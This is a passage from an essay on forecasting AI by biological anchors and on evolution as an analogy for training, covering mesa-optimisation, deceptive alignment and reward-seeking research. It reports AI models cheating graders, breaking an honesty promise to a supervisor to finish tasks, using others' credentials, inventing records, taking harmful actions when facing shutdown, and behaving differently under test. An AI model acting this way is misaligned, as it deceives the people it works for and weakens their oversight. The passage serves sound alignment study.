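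Cotra combined these guesses with projections of computer prices, spending and improvements in algorithms. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, as Scott Alexander (2022) reported in *Biological Anchors*.

Evolution influenced this forecast more than the 10% probability assigned to the evolution anchor suggests. The genome and long-horizon anchors also assume that an AI needs some ability that natural selection improved over many generations, such as learning a new skill quickly. Together, the three anchors account for 35% of the probability.

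### How Cotra reached 10⁴¹

Cotra multiplied the time since the first nervous systems by the amount of computation going on in animals at any moment. Nervous systems are about 600 million years old, which is 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, and she rounded this down to 10¹⁶. For the computation she used nematodes, tiny worms that live in enormous numbers in soil and water. She assumed that 10²¹ of them are alive at a time and that each one's nervous system does the equivalent of 10,000 operations a second:

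10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP a second = 10²⁵ FLOP a second,

10²⁵ FLOP a second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Seven billion humans at 10¹⁵ operations a second each perform 7 × 10²⁴ operations a second in total, nearly as many as the worms. But for almost all of this history there were few humans or none, so she left them out.

Cotra also left out insects, which supplied most of the neurons in Shulman and Bostrom's 2012 estimate. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so 10²¹ such worms have about 3 × 10²³, while Shulman and Bostrom put the number of insect neurons at 10²⁴. Including insects at the same 33 operations a second per neuron would roughly quadruple Cotra's total. That is a small correction given that she allowed for errors of several powers of ten. She also said she had spent the least time on this anchor.

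The 2012 figure looks very different from 10⁴¹, but mainly because it is a rate, the speed needed to finish the job in one year. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so Cotra's total converts to

10⁴¹ ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3 × 10³³ FLOPS.

Converted in the other direction, the corrected 2012 range of 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS becomes 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP is about a third of the low end of that range. It would be far too low if a simulation had to reproduce neurons in as much detail as the higher estimates assume.

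### Evolution as an upper limit

Cotra used 10⁴¹ FLOP mostly as an upper limit. She thought there was a 90% chance that this much computation would be enough, even with the methods of 2020, and she didn't expect anyone to use that much.

Cotra's best evidence was that AI had already done well with far less computation than evolution used. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II at a professional level, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. By her main estimate, all the animals on Earth together perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If training were as inefficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish. Evolution never selected for skill at StarCraft, so the comparison is slightly unfair, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. Cotra also expected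 engineers to do better than evolution by using smaller populations and clearer tests of ability.

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that Cotra had counted the computation done by animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Animals evolved while finding food and escaping from one another, so a computer that repeats the process has to simulate some of this as well. If simulating the environment takes a thousand times as much computation as simulating the brains, the total rises to 10⁴⁴ FLOP. Cotra had partly allowed for such omissions. She thought engineers could improve on evolution in fairly obvious ways, but she didn't lower her estimate to reflect this because she might have left something out.

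The selection effect applies to this estimate as it did to the 2012 one, so 10⁴¹ is a limit only for people who already accept that intelligence was not too hard to evolve, or who have evidence from AI that training works much better than evolution did. Cotra had some of this evidence from AI by 2020, but Moravec never did.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, thought critics were wrong to expect these numbers to pinpoint when AI would arrive. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that even the expensive anchors, including evolution, would probably become affordable this century. Someone who accepts this can expect transformative AI this century without knowing how people will build it, because if a very wasteful method becomes affordable by 2100, a better method probably will too, and sooner.

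### "The trick that never works"

In December 2021, Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a long attack on the whole approach. It is written as a series of imaginary conversations with Moravec in 1988, an unnamed person on the internet in about 2006, and Open Philanthropy in 2020. Each takes a number from biology, finds the year when computers will reach it, and explains why the last person used the wrong number. Moravec counts the computation a brain does. The person on the internet counts the computation evolution did to produce brains, something like 10⁴³ operations (Yudkowsky had forgotten the exact figure). Open Philanthropy counts the computation needed to train a network the size of a brain.

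Yudkowsky's main objection was that the date depends on three things, and forecasters can graph only the first: how fast computers are improving, how fast people are learning to build minds, and how much computation it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AI will arrive in the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use electricity differently. He argued that they also use computation differently, and that comparing them by computation seems more reasonable only because people understand that difference less well.

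The comparison of computation with electric power is clever but goes too far. More computation has repeatedly made programs smarter, in chess, vision and language, while more electricity never has. Computation is therefore worth forecasting in a way that wattage isn't. This doesn't show that brains or worms are the right basis for estimating how much computation AI will need, and Yudkowsky's objection to using them stands.

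He also argued that the estimate based on evolution was sure to be too high. Repeating evolution appeals to people who have no idea how to design a mind, and knowledge of how to design one only increases. He suggested that anyone who insisted on basing forecasts on biology should use two bad anchors, the computation needed to evolve brains and the computation needed to run one, and expect the real requirement to fall from the first towards the second over time. By his reckoning, gradient descent had already lowered it by ten orders of magnitude.

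The Open Philanthropy character in Yudkowsky's dialogue asks how an estimate can be uninformative and also too high. Yudkowsky admitted that there was "some justice" in this and separated his two claims. He thought that the biological estimates were very weak evidence about when AI would arrive, and, for other reasons, that it would arrive well before 2050.

### The same author, two uses of evolution

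In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that evolution building a brain and people building AI were "just too dissimilar" for us to use the first to estimate how much computing the second needs. He had by then spent fourteen years using evolution to explain why an AI might not want what its makers intended, and critics of that argument make much the same objection to it.

The two positions are compatible, though. The amount of computation a search needs depends on the details of how it works, and a better algorithm can cut it a thousandfold without changing the result. The most modest version of the goals argument relies only on a general feature of evolution, that selecting for results can leave the motives behind them open, and a faster search can share that feature. This defends the claim that an AI might end up with unintended goals. It gives much less support to the claim that an AI probably will, because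 that probability, like the amount of computation, depends on the details of training.

Yudkowsky rejected only the feasibility argument's claim that human-level AI would arrive "before long". He still held that people would build it eventually, since human brains show that the problem has a solution. McCarthy had made the same distinction in 1976, when he accepted Moravec's optimism but not his calculations.

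Shulman continued to use evolution for both purposes. In a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared humans with other primates to judge how far scaling might take AI. He described the human brain as largely an enlarged primate brain with a longer childhood to learn in, much as a newer language model is a larger network with more training data. This comparison avoids most of Yudkowsky's objection because it doesn't require converting neurons into FLOP. It suggests that enlarging a learning system can produce new abilities without a new design. But it doesn't show how much enlargement is enough, so forecasters can't derive a date from it without numbers from another source.

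### Replies to the attack

Several readers thought Yudkowsky had treated Moravec unfairly. Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010, which Paul Christiano, in the comments, called uncharitable and probably a misreading. In his 1988 book, Moravec gave 2010 only as a date for the hardware, and another reader pointed out that he predicted human equivalence for 2028. The forecast Yudkowsky used as an example of failure had therefore not yet come due.

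Replying for Open Philanthropy in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021), Karnofsky wrote that most of the criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how people would develop transformative AI. This is a fair defense of the forecast as a limit, since a limit doesn't need to describe the route people will take. But the forecast also gave a median date of 2052, which was the figure people quoted.

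In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Shulman defended using computation to forecast AI at all. He wrote that the computing power available to AI had grown by many powers of ten, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few powers of ten, and that hardware seemed to account for more of the progress. He concluded that forecasters should focus most on the input that changes most. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, asked whether any realistic amount of extra hardware would let an old chess-style search program match AlphaGo.

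According to Christiano's figures, today's algorithms would have cut the cost of the computing needed to win the 1995 computer chess championship about 50-fold, and today's hardware would have cut it far more than 1,000-fold. By that measure hardware matters more, but no practical amount of it would raise the 1995 program to the standard of 2015. Both sides were therefore partly right. Computation drives progress, but only through algorithms that can use it, and a forecaster in 1995 could not have known which algorithms those would be.

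### How the limit has fared

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that the computation in such training runs has since grown about 3.6-fold a year. Six years of that gives

10²³ × 3.6⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

One of the largest training runs of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, fits this reasonably well. The research group Epoch estimates that it used around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Evolution's total is 200 trillion times larger. At 10²⁵ operations a second, the world's animals do as much computation in 50 seconds as that entire training run.

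The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because Cotra's anchors assume 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, a 2025 training run is equivalent to a 2020 run about 240 times as large, or about 10²⁹ FLOP. That is still twelve orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor, and it puts current models between the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, near the bottom of her range.

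With this much training, models prove new theorems and write software, often finishing programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are not yet transformative in Cotra's sense, because they have not raised world growth to anything like 30% a year, but they can do far more than one would expect from 50 seconds of evolution.

The limit therefore looks correct but almost useless. For 10⁴¹ FLOP to be too low, transformative AI would have to need more than a trillion times as much computation as current training runs, and hardly anyone now expects that. This is little evidence for the reasoning behind the number, because a limit this high could be correct even if the reasoning were wrong. Nobody has tested whether 10⁴¹ FLOP of something like natural selection would produce intelligence, or has any reason to pay for the experiment. The limit was more useful in 2020, when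 some people thought that training neural networks might never be enough at any scale, and had to explain why even as much computation as evolution used would fail.

Even then it had little effect on the median. In Cotra's table, the three cheapest anchors carry 35% of the probability, and the medium-horizon one brings the total to 65%, so the halfway point falls there. Take evolution out and the halfway point is still there. Alexander found the same for the other extreme anchors, which more or less cancelled out. (He also gives the evolutionary figure as 10⁴⁵, ten thousand times what Cotra wrote.)

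In his account, the forecast was too late mainly because of an input unrelated to biology. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about 200% more efficient. With her other assumptions, her estimate implied that *effective compute*, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew about 10.7-fold. Over five years, the predicted rate multiplies effective compute by about 600 and the actual rate by about 140,000. Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress largely on one study of image recognition, and had said that she had done very little research on this part of the model. Tom Davidson's later version of the forecast gives 2030 when it uses the measured growth rates.

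Yudkowsky's record is mixed. He had mocked the same input in particular, saying that the slow rate Cotra assumed would imply that someone could have matched AlphaGo with the methods of 2006 and only 8 to 16 times as much computing. He was also right that 2050 was too late. But he expected that either a new approach would replace deep learning or the existing one would stop yielding progress, and he suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Developers have added a good deal since then, including much more training by trial and error, but they still train large neural networks with gradient descent, and the networks have kept improving.

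### What forecasters use now

In 2020 no AI could do any substantial part of a researcher's job, so nobody could measure how close AI was to doing the whole job. Forecasters relied on biology instead. They now have measurements, and the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts on them.

Its central milestone is the Automated Coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their original model predicted when this milestone would arrive from the length of the programming tasks AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The forecasters use the evaluation group METR's measurements of these lengths to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs.

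As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the best model can complete five-hour tasks, an Automated Coder has to complete 160-hour ones, and the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles whenever effective compute triples. Going from 5 to 160 hours takes five doublings, and therefore 3⁵ = 243 times as much effective compute. At 10.7-fold growth a year, that takes about 2.3 years.

The forecasters still ask Cotra's question: how much effective compute a milestone needs and when companies will have it. But they answer it using programming tasks rather than worms or brains. The August update added methods based on two more non-biological quantities, AI companies' revenue and *uplift*, which is the amount by which AI speeds up the work of the people who use it.

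The new method also has weaknesses. Test tasks are tidier than most real work, forecasters have to guess what task length is long enough, and the trend in task length could change. But new evidence can change the forecast quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months of new results. The August update moved the group's forecasts only slightly earlier, but the group felt somewhat more confident in them because its models and evidence had improved. New AI results could not have moved the evolutionary anchor in this way, because it depends on facts about the past, such as how many worms have lived.

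## Evolution as a comparison for training neural networks, 2019 to 2026

Forecasters no longer needed comparisons with worms once they could measure AI directly. People who argued about AI's goals had much less to measure, so they kept using evolution as a comparison, but from 2019 they made it more specific. In his 2007 essays, Yudkowsky had compared natural selection with optimisation of any kind, while later writers compared it with gradient descent, the method companies use to train neural networks. This gave critics a more definite claim to dispute.

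### Bottle caps and red doors

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) separated what a designer selects a system for from what the system itself pursues. They gave the example of a bottle cap, which a person picked from many possible tools because it keeps water in a bottle, though the cap itself isn't trying to do so. They call something an optimiser only if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well by a standard represented inside it. Most image classifiers, like the bottle cap, do not search in this way.

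If planning helps with a task, however, training may find weights that make the network plan. Gradient descent, the *base optimiser*, searches for weights that do well on the *base objective*, which the programmers wrote. The network, now a *mesa-optimiser* (from "mesa", coined as the opposite of "meta"), searches for actions that do well on its own *mesa-objective*. This is whatever goal training happened to find that led to good scores, not one that anybody wrote.

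"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained on mazes in which every door is red. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An agent that wants to reach doors and an agent that wants to reach red things earn the same reward in every training maze, so the reward can't favour either. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the first agent goes to a door and the second goes to a red object. The second agent is still as good at getting through mazes as it was in training, but it has the wrong goal.

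Hubinger and colleagues used the term *inner alignment problem* for the task of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective. The *outer alignment problem* is the task of matching the base objective to what the programmers want. Natural selection can illustrate only the inner problem, because it has no programmer whose goals could differ from fitness.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) treats evolution as the base optimiser and human brains as mesa-optimisers. Plants only carry out responses that selection favoured, but people plan, so they can do things none of their ancestors did, such as build computers or decide not to have children. A footnote says the analogy would not survive "intense scrutiny" but serves as an illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof. The paper also drops an older term, "optimization daemons", partly because it came from discussions of humans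 and evolution.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" was right to be cautious about the comparison with evolution. Evolution shows only that a search can produce a mind with a different goal, and the paper said that researchers understood very poorly when training would produce a mesa-optimiser. The outcome that most worried the paper's authors was *deceptive alignment*, in which a network understands the base objective and pursues it during training only to protect some other goal. This has no real precedent in evolution, because no ancestral animal knew that selection was happening and so none could pretend to go along with it.

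### From illustration to main evidence

Yudkowsky relied much more heavily on the human case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of some forty reasons why he expected AI to kill everyone. He wrote that training an AI hard on an exact measure of error doesn't make that measure the AI's goal. His evidence was human evolution, the only known case of a search producing general intelligence. Natural selection applied a simple criterion for a very long time, and people still don't pursue it. By this argument, a company couldn't get a kind AI just by rewarding kindness, even if it could measure kindness perfectly. He added that nobody knew how to check an AI's goals, only its behavior.

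One case can't support much confidence by itself. Suppose someone starts out completely ignorant of how often such searches miss their target, and then sees one search miss. The usual formula for this situation, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the next search a chance of

(1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2) = 2/3

of missing too. That would be alarming, but it is a long way from near certainty, and it assumes that the two searches are alike.

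Yudkowsky and Soares brought the comparison to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of their examples, sucralose, extends Yudkowsky's 2007 point about the craving for sugar. An alien who understood natural selection perfectly might have predicted that humans would like honey, but probably not that they would invent and buy a sweetener that supplies almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that an AI's goals would depend on its training in ways too complicated to foresee, and would almost certainly not be what its makers wanted.

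The sucralose example supports the claim that nobody can predict such goals in detail. It is weaker evidence that those goals will be far from the target, since most of the sweet things people eat still contain sugar. The book's argument that an unpredicted goal would lead to everyone's death also depends on a claim Yudkowsky made in 2009, that a future missing even part of what people value is worth very little.

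### The comparison part by part

A recent model makes the comparison easier to check. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model trained first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks.

| | Human evolution | Beam | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the process adjusts | A genome of about 3 billion DNA letters | 501 billion weights | Poor, because a genome is a set of instructions for growing a brain |
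| What produces behaviour | A brain with something like 100 trillion connections | The same 501 billion weights | Poor, because selection never adjusts a brain directly |
| Where detailed knowledge comes from | One lifetime of experience, plus culture | 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then over 100 million attempts at tasks | Partial, because developers choose the material |
| What counts as success | Copies of genes in later generations | Error in predicting text, then a score for each attempt | Good, because both judge results and neither judges motives |

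The comparison's main fault is that a network's weights have to stand for both the genome and the brain. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits, at two bits per DNA letter. Specifying each of the brain's 100 trillion connections with a single bit would take about 17,000 genomes. Genes can therefore set only the brain's broad layout and some built-in rewards, and experience has to shape the rest, whereas gradient descent can adjust every weight in a network.

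The amount of feedback also differs. Natural selection provides roughly one feedback signal per lifetime, and there have been about 240,000 human generations since the split from chimpanzees. Training a model to predict text provides feedback on each of trillions of tokens, so it shapes the model's behavior far more tightly.

Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection. A model may work on a programming task for hours and receive one score at the end. If the score is good, training makes everything the model did more likely, including steps that contributed nothing. Companies have added more of this kind of training since 2019, so the comparison with evolution has become somewhat better.

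### Genes at one remove

In a 2023 essay on the sharp left turn, Quintin Pope had already objected that selection can't directly change a desire that leads people away from fitness. It can only favour genes that happen to build slightly different brains a generation later. Gradient descent changes the parameters that produced a mistake moments after it occurs. On this view, people use contraception because selection had such indirect control over them, whereas developers have more direct control over the networks they train.

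The red-door example suggests a reply, since it doesn't involve genes. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed the same thing with a real agent. They trained it on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Direct control over the weights had not prevented this, because "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training.

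But when the researchers placed the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels, the agent did much better. So direct control over training doesn't prevent the wrong goal from appearing, but it makes the goal easier to correct once someone has thought of a situation that exposes it. Natural selection could not have made this kind of correction for contraception, because early humans were never exposed to modern contraceptives.

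### A childhood instead of an evolution

Pope and Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, thought that training should be compared with learning in one brain during one lifetime, not with evolution. In their comparison, connections in the brain correspond to weights, experience to training data, and the genome to decisions that the programmers make before training starts.

Turner argued that genes can't directly make a person care about honesty or about a grandmother, because each brain forms those concepts in a slightly different place. Genes can only install simple rewards, such as those for sugar or warmth. People then come to value what they were doing and who they were with when the rewards arrived, but usually not the reward itself. Few parents, for example, would give up their children in exchange for electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centre. Turner inferred that reward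 builds habits into a network and doesn't automatically become the network's goal. If that's right, developers are rather like parents, who can't dictate a child's values but often do reasonably well.

Learning within a person's lifetime is closer than evolution to the way training gives a particular network its values. But this is only partly reassuring. Children are born with social instincts that evolved over millions of years, and networks lack these, so the same upbringing might have quite different results. People also end up wanting things other than what their reward circuits respond to. The comparison with human learning therefore still gives reason to expect a mismatch between reward and values, but a different one from the mismatch evolution suggests, with some hope of steering it.

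### What developers can do that evolution could not

The philosopher Will MacAskill made a related criticism in his review of the 2025 book. He accepted that evolution shows training can miss its target, but denied that it shows training probably will. He argued that developers try to produce AIs that behave well in unfamiliar situations and can look for the situations where they don't, whereas evolution involved no such effort to produce creatures that would keep maximising fitness in unfamiliar surroundings.

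Some of this is now routine. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes counting signs of misbehaviour at successive stages of reinforcement learning and using the counts to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. The company also uses other AI agents to search for failures. These agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user.

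Developers can also explain to a model the values they want it to have, which natural selection could not do. A team led by Chloe Li trained models on documents about their intended values before showing them any examples of good behaviour. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the method cut one model's rate of harmful actions from 54% to 7% in tests where it faced being shut down. Another part of the study fits the goals argument better. The team trained two identical models on the same examples of preferences about cheese. One had first been trained on documents that attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. The first then leaned pro-American on questions of policy, while the second preferred affordable things in art and fashion. Identical training on behaviour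 had not settled the models' values, as the red doors would suggest, but the developers could influence those values through the documents. The team had not tested whether the method's effects would survive reinforcement learning.

The results of this effort vary widely between companies. Gray Swan, a security company, measured how often models cheat on a task to get a better score. The rates, reported in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to more than 10% for models from several other companies, with two Anthropic models at 4.1%. An agent with fifty chances a day to cheat would do so about three times a week at 0.8%, and five times a day at 10%. This range suggests that how developers train their models matters a great deal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that bad goals are all but inevitable.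 The rates don't show what goals the best models have, since a model can have an odd goal that gives it no reason to cheat.

Correction also has drawbacks. Gao and Wolitzky's *Training for Alignment* (2026) presents an economic model of a trainer who can train an agent only in some situations and must hope the lesson carries over to the rest. The best policy is usually to over-correct, asking for more than the trainer wants in the training situations so that the agent's preferences shift far enough elsewhere. But this policy depends on knowing which preferences the agent could end up with. If any preferences are possible, the trainer can't count on the lesson carrying over, and a sufficiently pessimistic trainer may do best not to train the agent.

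Yudkowsky and Soares give a more basic answer: all this correcting has to succeed while people can still switch the AI off, and methods that work on a weak system may fail the first time they are used on a strong one. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that this argument requires a sudden jump in ability, which the book does too little to defend. Even gradual progress helps only if tests reveal the failures, and a model may detect that it is being tested. OpenAI found that models that tended to reason about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what most people would have feared. The tests still did not accurately measure how the models behaved in real use.

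### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell argued on LessWrong in 2023 that human evolution is a success story for alignment, because a powerful new kind of mind appeared and has done very well by evolution's own standard. There are more than eight billion people and perhaps 300,000 chimpanzees. Another reader had made the same point earlier, imagining that Darwin would be fairly content to see a million humans become seven billion. Someone replied that no population size counts as enough for selection, so one could equally have called a million humans a success because a million is more than a thousand.

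Soares had tried in 2022 to separate how well people do at fitness from whether they care about it. He asked readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of scenery and art with a device that does the same job better by calculation. The offer includes an adjustment to cancel out any resulting loss of attractiveness to mates. Someone who wanted only fitness would accept. That person would also accept being killed if their atoms became a machine devoted to spreading their genes. Nearly everyone finds the second offer horrible. Soares also pointed out that parents would keep loving children who moved their minds into computers and no longer had any genes.

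Soares is right about what people want, and the population figure doesn't measure what selection increases. Selection favours one variant over another within a population. If every couple raised four children, the population would double each generation without any variant becoming more common relative to the others. The species grew mainly because farming and medicine kept more people alive. Since the 1960s, as people have become richer and contraception has spread, the average number of children per woman has fallen from about five to a little over two. In 2023 a Dutch court banned a man from donating sperm to new families after he had fathered at least 550 children. Hardly anyone envied him, though his reproductive fitness was more than 200 times that of an average father.

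Cannell's side has the stronger argument on whether an AI must want exactly what its developers want. Developers need it to serve human interests, and it might do so without sharing all their goals, just as people have so far spread their genes without aiming to. Soares answered that two goals that roughly agree tend to diverge when something pursues one of them to an extreme. A commenter on his argument noted that if humans settle the galaxy, they will have spread their genes further than any other animal could. But they will have spread none if they go as software, as Moravec hoped. People reached a population of eight billion while they had little power to change what they are, so that number is weak evidence about which of these they will choose.

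### Pleasing the grader

The founders of Mechanize, an AI company, complained in late 2025 that the book's story makes no predictions testable before the disaster. Researchers have since found ways to test part of it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether models come to care about the *grader*, the automatic process that scores their attempts in training.

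As with the red doors, two different goals can produce the same behavior. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that serves the user and a model that serves the grader behave the same way. Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what a model believes. They generated thousands of false documents, such as memos and news articles, which claimed for instance that the grader prefers one way of writing a loop and users prefer another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how an AI responds, so the model had no behavior to imitate. If each copy writes loops the way it was taught the grader prefers, the model is serving the grader. The team first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it correctly identified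 that party.

They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents described conflicts between users and OpenAI's leadership or European law, with no grader involved, the results changed much less from version to version. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did so.

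| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These versions lacked the safety training that a released model gets, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The trend may also not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, from the start of December, vigji (2026) reported being unable to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo is much less capable, and its developers presumably gave it far less reinforcement learning, so both results can be right.

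The o3 result supports the conclusion of the goals argument but fits its evolutionary story badly. OpenAI's leaders did not want a model that lies when it thinks lying will score well, but by the late stage o3 did this. The human parallel to a reward-seeking model would be a person who reads in the newspaper which behaviour currently spreads the most genes and changes their life accordingly. People don't do that, and Yudkowsky used that fact to argue that training on a score doesn't produce something that pursues the score. Turner's comparison with childhood supported the same conclusion, but late o3 did pursue the score to some extent. This looks more like what Hubinger and colleagues called an outer alignment problem, in which the score differs from what the developers want and the model follows the score.

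The experiment can't show what goal the model ultimately pursues. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. In the second case, the inner alignment problem remains.

### Traits that nobody rewarded

Other researchers have borrowed evolutionary biology's mathematics and left the analogy behind. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that an equation the geneticist George Price published in 1970 also describes reinforcement learning. Let *s* be how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let *ω* be the factor by which one step of training changes that answer's probability. If the trait is something visible in the answer itself, then

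change in the average trait = covariance of *ω* and *s*.

In words, a trait spreads if the answers that have it tend to be the ones training makes more likely. Suppose a model gets multiple-choice questions with a hint from the user, and out of every 100 answers it gives:

| | Agrees with the hint | Disagrees with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 20 |
| Wrong | 10 | 40 |

A training step that rewards only correctness might make each correct answer 20% more likely and each wrong one 20% less likely. The top row then becomes 36 and 24, and the bottom row becomes 8 and 32. Agreement rises from 40 to 44, although the reward did not depend on it.

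Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that did arithmetic questions with hints. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in later tests. This is the craving for sweet food in miniature, since the model learned to follow something that had usually gone along with success and kept following it when it led to mistakes. (Their own biological example, the long tail of the male widowbird, works less well. They present the tail as a mere passenger, but in the experiment they cite, males with artificially lengthened tails did mate more.)

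Price's equation tracked the spread closely but did not forecast it, because calculating *ω* required the model from after each training step as well as before it. Like the most general form of Hamilton's rule, the equation is true almost by definition, and it shows which traits spread, but not why training favoured them.

Teun van der Weij and six colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tried to fill that gap in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework breaks the change in a trait into separate pressures from training, which they measured in several reinforcement learning set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

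*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, illustrates the reasoning. Suppose a company can run 10,000 attempts. If it spreads them evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works for only one kind gets 1,000 attempts of practice. With 1,000 kinds, each such trick gets ten. Working out what the grader checks is useful for every kind, so that habit can get up to 10,000 attempts of practice in either case, if practice on one kind of task carries over to the others. The model assumes that it does, and that thinking about the grader helps on average. One commenter pointed out that there would be little reason for the AI to learn the habit if it only duplicated skills the AI already had.

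This is a problem for the optimistic reply to Langosco's coin experiment. Varied training does break the link between coins and the right-hand end of a level, but it can't separate reward-seeking from high scores, and it may strengthen the habit of working out what gets them. Hubinger and colleagues worried about goals that fail when the surroundings change, whereas reward-seeking persists in any surroundings that still have a grader.

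None of this mathematics favours bad traits over good ones. Another commenter observed that arithmetic also carries over between tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI researchers added a small amount of training on honesty, humility about its knowledge, and concern for people's well-being, and the model improved on 44 of 53 independent tests. Training on health conversations alone also reduced cheating elsewhere. This is good evidence that developers can deliberately make decent behaviour spread, whereas selection was not a deliberate process. The evidence is weaker than it could be because a model that had learned to please graders would also do well on a test of honesty.
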